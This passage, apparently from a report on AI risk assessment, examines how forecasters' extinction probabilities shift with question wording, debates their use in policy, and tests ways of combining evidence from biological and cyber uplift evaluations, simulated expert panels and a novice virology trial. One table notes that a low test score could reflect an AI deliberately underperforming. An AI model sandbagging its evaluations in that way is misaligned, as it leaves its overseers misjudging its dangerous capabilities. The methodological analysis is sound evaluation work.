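The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked for answers in the form "a 1 in X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Since the organisers changed both the format and the examples, the results don't show which mattered more.

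More respondents would not have helped, because averaging reduces only the errors that people don't share. If answers to one wording typically varied by a factor of 100, the average of 912 answers on a logarithmic scale would be precise to within about 16%. But the medians for the two wordings differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of 800 or more. The median, the geometric mean and track-record weights can't correct this error, because each combines answers to the same question.

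Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected, since they are more used to probabilities and many had already thought about these risks. Even a much smaller effect could be larger than the difference between pooling rules. If the "1 in X" format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, their median of 3% for extinction by 2100 would become 0.03%. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are also sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which alternative wordings shifted the median date by decades.

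Analysts can also misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording in its report after criticism, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect that share of the panel to choose "rapid progress".

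### Should policymakers use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three possible sources for such an estimate. The first is past cases, which insurers use, but AI has never caused human extinction and no past event is similar enough to count. The second is theory. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but no comparable theory predicts what AI developers and governments will do. The third is personal judgment, which might be good enough if forecasters had shown skill at this kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can't show this, because the events are too rare to score. They recommend policies that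 would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities make people accountable, since anyone can check later who was consistently right about AI progress. Hickman also sees them as adding to scenario planning rather than replacing it. The accountability argument is strong for questions that resolve within a few years but weaker for extinction, because accuracy in the tournament had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk.

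A second reply is that policymakers can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. *False Dichotomy Alert* makes this point against the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who want extreme caution about systemic risks. The authors ask how anyone could justify such caution without a tacit judgment of how likely the events are. The same applies to a policymaker who rejects a costly safeguard because the risk is unproven. If a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe, it is worth buying when

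probability of the catastrophe > 2 × cost of the safeguard / loss from the catastrophe

Anyone who rejects it because of its cost therefore implicitly believes that the probability is below that level. Uncertainty doesn't favour inaction either, because an unreliable estimate could be too low as easily as too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that track records can't currently establish which estimate of extinction risk is correct, and the wording effect strengthens their case. But how much this matters depends on the cost of the policy. If the safeguard costs 0.1% of what the catastrophe would destroy, it is worth buying when the probability is above 0.2%. The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% and 12%, are both well above that. If the safeguard costs 2.5%, the threshold is 5%, which lies between the medians, so the two groups should make opposite decisions. A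 policymaker could then reasonably ask for better evidence, but more forecasts of the same kind would be unlikely to provide it.

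## Testing combination rules when the harm has not occurred

An assessor who can't score a rule against real catastrophes can still look for faults in it. The assessor can check whether the evidence meets the rule's conditions, test the rule in artificial worlds where the answer is known, look for estimates that contradict each other, or run experiments on a single step of a scenario.

### A checklist for equal weights

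We can ask whether any set of AI evidence meets the conditions under which equal weights lose little accuracy. The table does this for the four tests for known biological weapons discussed earlier, which come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The scores were 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks, 0.58 on the virology quiz, and one pathogen out of ten on the DNA test.

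| Question | Answer for the four tests |
|---|---|
| Does the assessor know each indicator's direction? | Yes, although a low score could also mean deliberate underperformance |
| Do the indicators correlate positively? | Probably for the three virology tests, less clearly for the DNA test |
| Is one indicator dominant? | Possibly the DNA test, if attackers have no other way to get materials |
| Are the indicators on a common scale? | No |
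| How many outcomes are there per weight? | None |

Because the four scores have no common scale, their average depends heavily on how the assessor rescales them. The plain average is 0.59. If the assessor first divides each score by its reference mark (0.80 for the long tasks, the experts' average of 0.22 for the quiz, and ten out of ten for the DNA test), the average is 1.21, and more than half of it comes from the quiz. Both calculations weight the scores equally, but the first result looks moderate and the second alarming. An assessor could avoid this by standardising each score against those of many other AI systems, if they had all taken the same tests.

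A dominant indicator would be a bigger problem. If attackers can't get the materials, virology skill can't make up for that, so a sum is the wrong formula whatever its weights. The assessor would do better to average the three virology tests and treat the DNA test as a separate step.

Weights cannot be fitted here. The closest thing to an outcome would be a trial measuring how much an AI system helped real people. Dawes's rule of thumb is 15 to 20 cases per indicator, so fitting four weights would need 60 to 80 such trials, each with a different AI system. This does not show that equal weights are accurate, because the answers about direction and dominance are expert judgments that nobody has checked against outcomes.

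### Simulated worlds

In a simulation, the analyst invents a world and so knows the right answer. The analyst can then compare a simple rule and a full Bayesian model against that answer.

1. Choose how many systems are dangerous, how accurate each test is, and how the tests depend on one another.
2. Create thousands of artificial systems. For each one, draw at random whether it is dangerous, and then draw its test results.
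3. Give each rule only what a real assessor would have, such as a small sample of past cases or an assumption about which tests are independent.
4. Apply the rules to new artificial systems and compare their probabilities with the correct ones, which follow from the choices in step 1 by Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat with different amounts of dependence and data, including worlds that violate the Bayesian model's assumptions.

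With only three tests, the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. Suppose half of all systems are dangerous, and tests A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, but half the time B repeats A's result. The simple rule counts the positive results and gives the share of systems with that count that are dangerous, which is 4% for zero positives, 32% for one, 68% for two and 96% for three. The correct probabilities have an expected Brier score of 0.106, and the last column of the table shows how much worse each rule's expected score is.

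| Rule | Probability of danger if only C is positive | Extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model with the right structure | 40% | 0 |
| Count of positive results | 32% | 0.004 |
| Bayesian model that treats all three tests as independent | 20% | 0.010 |
| Bayesian model that links B to C instead of A | 20% | 0.013 |

The count is less accurate than the right Bayesian model but more accurate than either wrong one. Linking the wrong pair of tests is worse than ignoring dependence, so adding dependence to a model helps only if the modeller has some idea which tests are dependent.

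So far the count has had the unfair advantage of using the correct shares, which an assessor would have to learn from past cases. A Bayesian model that assumes nothing about structure has to learn a separate probability for each of the eight possible patterns of results, while the count needs only four probabilities. With n past cases, learning adds roughly 1.2/n to the Brier score of the eight-pattern model and 0.5/n to that of the count. Overall, the count is more accurate up to about 180 cases. The total extra score with 100 cases is about 0.009 for the count and 0.012 for the eight-pattern model. With 1,000 cases, it is about 0.004 for the count and 0.001 for the eight-pattern model.

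The results of the published simulations in earlier sections depend heavily on the world being simulated. A different pooling rule was best in each of Tammet and colleagues' three cases, and Elliott and Liao's search for the best group of forecasters did better than the plain average in one world and worse in another.

A simulation can therefore show which conditions favour a rule, but not whether those conditions hold for AI risk. An assessor can match some settings to real data, such as the number of past cases and the overall correlation between benchmarks. The setting that mattered most in the three-test world was how strongly the tests agree among equally dangerous systems, and nobody can measure that without knowing which systems are dangerous. The safest course is to try a wide range of values and prefer a rule that performs tolerably across all of them. The assessor should also fix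 the range before seeing any results, to avoid favouring one rule.

### Real questions with hidden answers

An analyst can also hide the answer to a real question and see how well a method recovers it. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, did this with panels of five simulated experts, each panel played by one language model. They gave a panel the results of several AI agents on one of three hacking benchmarks and asked it to estimate a result they had left out. The benchmarks had results for 10, 20 and 23 agents.

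For panels played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. A crude rule, predicting the average of the remaining agents, was off by 12.3, 20.0 and 16.7 points on the three benchmarks. The elaborate method clearly won here, probably because the panels knew something about the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and results fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. (A negative figure is not surprising, since leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest.)

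These tests use real outcomes, but their questions are easier than the ones that matter. Accuracy in predicting an agent's benchmark score may not carry over to estimating a criminal's chance of breaking into a company. The panels' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases. On the largest benchmark, the biggest error came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel was shown, and assessors of a new frontier system usually face the same situation.

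### Internal checks

Lorenz and Fritz distinguish between conditions that any reliable method must meet, such as responding to relevant evidence, and supporting evidence, such as agreement with human experts. A method that fails a necessary condition is unreliable, but one that passes may still be wrong. Most checks on AI risk models are of these two kinds.

In a **sensitivity analysis**, the analyst varies each input over its plausible range and records how much the result changes. Suppose a model multiplies the number of attackers, which could be wrong by a factor of 10, by their success rate, which could be wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the number of attackers accounts for about 92% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, so a more precise estimate of the success rate would hardly improve the result. But the analysis covers only the inputs in the model, so it can't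 reveal a route to harm that the modellers left out.

**Stability of the ranking.** Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs rank the same in importance when different experts supply the figures. They recommend measuring importance with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the analyst could add the inputs. If the ranking is stable, the experts' disagreements don't affect which input most needs further research, though the experts could all be overlooking the same thing.

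One test is whether the estimated risk rises when the attacker is stronger and falls when the defence is stronger. Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts passed, although in the later cyber models the experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system. Passing is weak evidence of accuracy, because estimates of 1%, 2% and 4% for three increasingly skilled attackers would pass, and so would estimates ten times as high.

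**Agreement between similar benchmarks.** Murray and colleagues took AI models with known results on both Cybench and BountyBench and estimated uplift separately from each benchmark. The paired estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, or 5.73% in relative terms. That is close for a single step, but if the estimates from one benchmark were 5.73% higher at each of ten steps, their product would be about 75% higher. The agreement may also have a trivial cause, because the same simulated experts made both estimates, which would have matched exactly if the experts had ignored the benchmarks and repeated the baseline figure.

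The trial with deliberate errors tests the human review. In it, an expert objected to three falsified probabilities out of twelve. The table shows what Murray and colleagues changed.

| Step of the attack | Team's estimate | Falsified estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
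| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

The expert knew that some figures might be false, though not which ones, and so would have been more alert than usual. A reviewer who catches half of such errors would catch all three one time in eight. Murray and colleagues print the expert's comments on the falsified steps but not on the other nine, so we can't tell how often the expert also objected to genuine estimates. The genuine figures were themselves uncertain, since the team noted that the source material for all three was weak. The expert agreed more with the team's figures than with the altered ones. This kind of check is useful for catching blunders, but it doesn't show that the team was right.

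### Why consistency is not accuracy

Suppose a multiplicative risk model passes all the checks on its estimates, and someone then divides every figure for the number of attackers by ten. The model still passes, because the inputs keep their order of importance, stronger attackers still raise the risk, and estimates from two benchmarks differ by the same percentage as before. But its estimate of the risk is now ten times lower. At least one of the two versions must be badly wrong, and these checks can't show which.

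Lorenz and Fritz found two panels making the same mistake when they repeated the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, using a different language model to play each panel. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. The panels were supposed to estimate the amount paid by a victim who pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Comparing the two panels with each other would not have revealed the mistake. Lorenz and Fritz found it by comparing the panels with human experts and reading the reasoning. After they reworded the question, one panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

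Discussion can also increase agreement without adding evidence. In the same study, simulated experts played by one language model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, but by only 0.5 points after seeing a summary of each other's views. The gap between different language models playing the same expert barely changed, falling from 4.8 to 4.4 points. An assessor who measured uncertainty by the spread within one panel would therefore have been far too confident.

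Agreement with human experts is better evidence, but human experts also disagree with each other. In an earlier study of how much AI helps criminals develop malware, the estimates of two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, so at least one panel was off by an average of 8.3 points or more. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of one human panel, so it was far from the other.

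### Controlled trials of a single step

A trial can check one step of a risk model against real outcomes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

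The table compares the share who completed the three core tasks with what people had expected.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. If the forecast success rate of 27% for the AI group had been right, four or fewer successes would occur in about one in a million trials. The forecast of 12% for the group without AI fits the result better, since five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time at that rate. Pooling the forecasters' answers did not remove the error, because their forecasts were too high on average.

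The trial is much less informative about how much AI multiplies the success rate. The forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the forecast. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

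Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team monitored. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this because so few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less confidence than one from an analysis planned in advance.

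An assessor can use such results to update a risk model. If the model uses the forecast of 27% for this step and counts it as 20 observations, adding the four successes among 77 people lowers the estimate to 9.7%. Ratios for individual tasks can't simply be multiplied, because they are not conditional on success in earlier tasks. For example, people could try to produce the virus only after succeeding at cell culture, so the result for virus production already reflects success at cell culture. Applying the 1.4-fold increase to each of the three core tasks would give almost a threefold increase overall, but the estimated increase for the whole sequence is only 1.3-fold in the same analysis.

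Novices' laboratory work is also only part of the total risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The forecast rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If better laboratory work by novices raised the risk only 1.3-fold, other changes would have to raise it almost fourfold to produce that fivefold increase. AI might have such an effect by helping people obtain materials or leading more of them to try, but Hong and colleagues did not test either. They used models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case.

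Assessors would learn more about combination rules from trials if they recorded their predictions beforehand, as Murray and colleagues hope to do for trials of AI-assisted hacking. An assessor could record one prediction from a plain average of experts' estimates and another from a detailed model, then score both against the result of each trial. A few trials would not be enough to show which rule is better, but they could reveal errors as large as the one in the forecast of 27%.

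### Do the rules lead to the same action?

Two rules can give different probabilities and still lead to the same decision. To check whether they do, an assessor chooses the probability above which an action is worthwhile, applies both rules to a range of plausible evidence, and records how often the resulting decisions differ and how serious the consequences of each difference would be.

In the three-test world, if a safeguard is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 50%, all four rules lead to the same decision about every system. The next table compares each rule with the correctly structured Bayesian model at a threshold of 30%, which applies if the safeguard costs 30% as much as the harm it would prevent.

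| Rule | Systems decided differently | Mistake | Average loss, as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of positive results | 8% | Unnecessary safeguards | 0.8% |
| All tests independent | 12% | Missing safeguards | 1.2% |
| B linked to C | 16% | Both | 1.6% |

The count errs on the side of caution here partly by luck. At a threshold of 35%, the count and the model that assumes independence would leave the same dangerous systems unprotected. At either threshold, the rules disagree only about systems with exactly one positive result, which make up a fifth of the total. An assessor could use the fuller analysis for those systems and the count for the rest.

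Whether combination rules agree also depends on the kind of decision. In the malware study, the two human panels and the two simulated ones all gave higher estimates as the AI system's assumed ability increased. For the most capable system, their estimates of the attackers' chance of success ranged from 38% to 82%. All four sets of estimates would support stronger safeguards for more capable systems, but they would lead to different decisions if action were required only above 50%.

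Agreement between two rules is more convincing when both indicate that the risk is too high than when both indicate that it is acceptable. Most AI risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be closer to lower bounds. If the figures are otherwise sound, adding the scenarios that both models leave out can only raise the totals, which could reverse a finding that the risk is below a threshold but not a finding that it is above.
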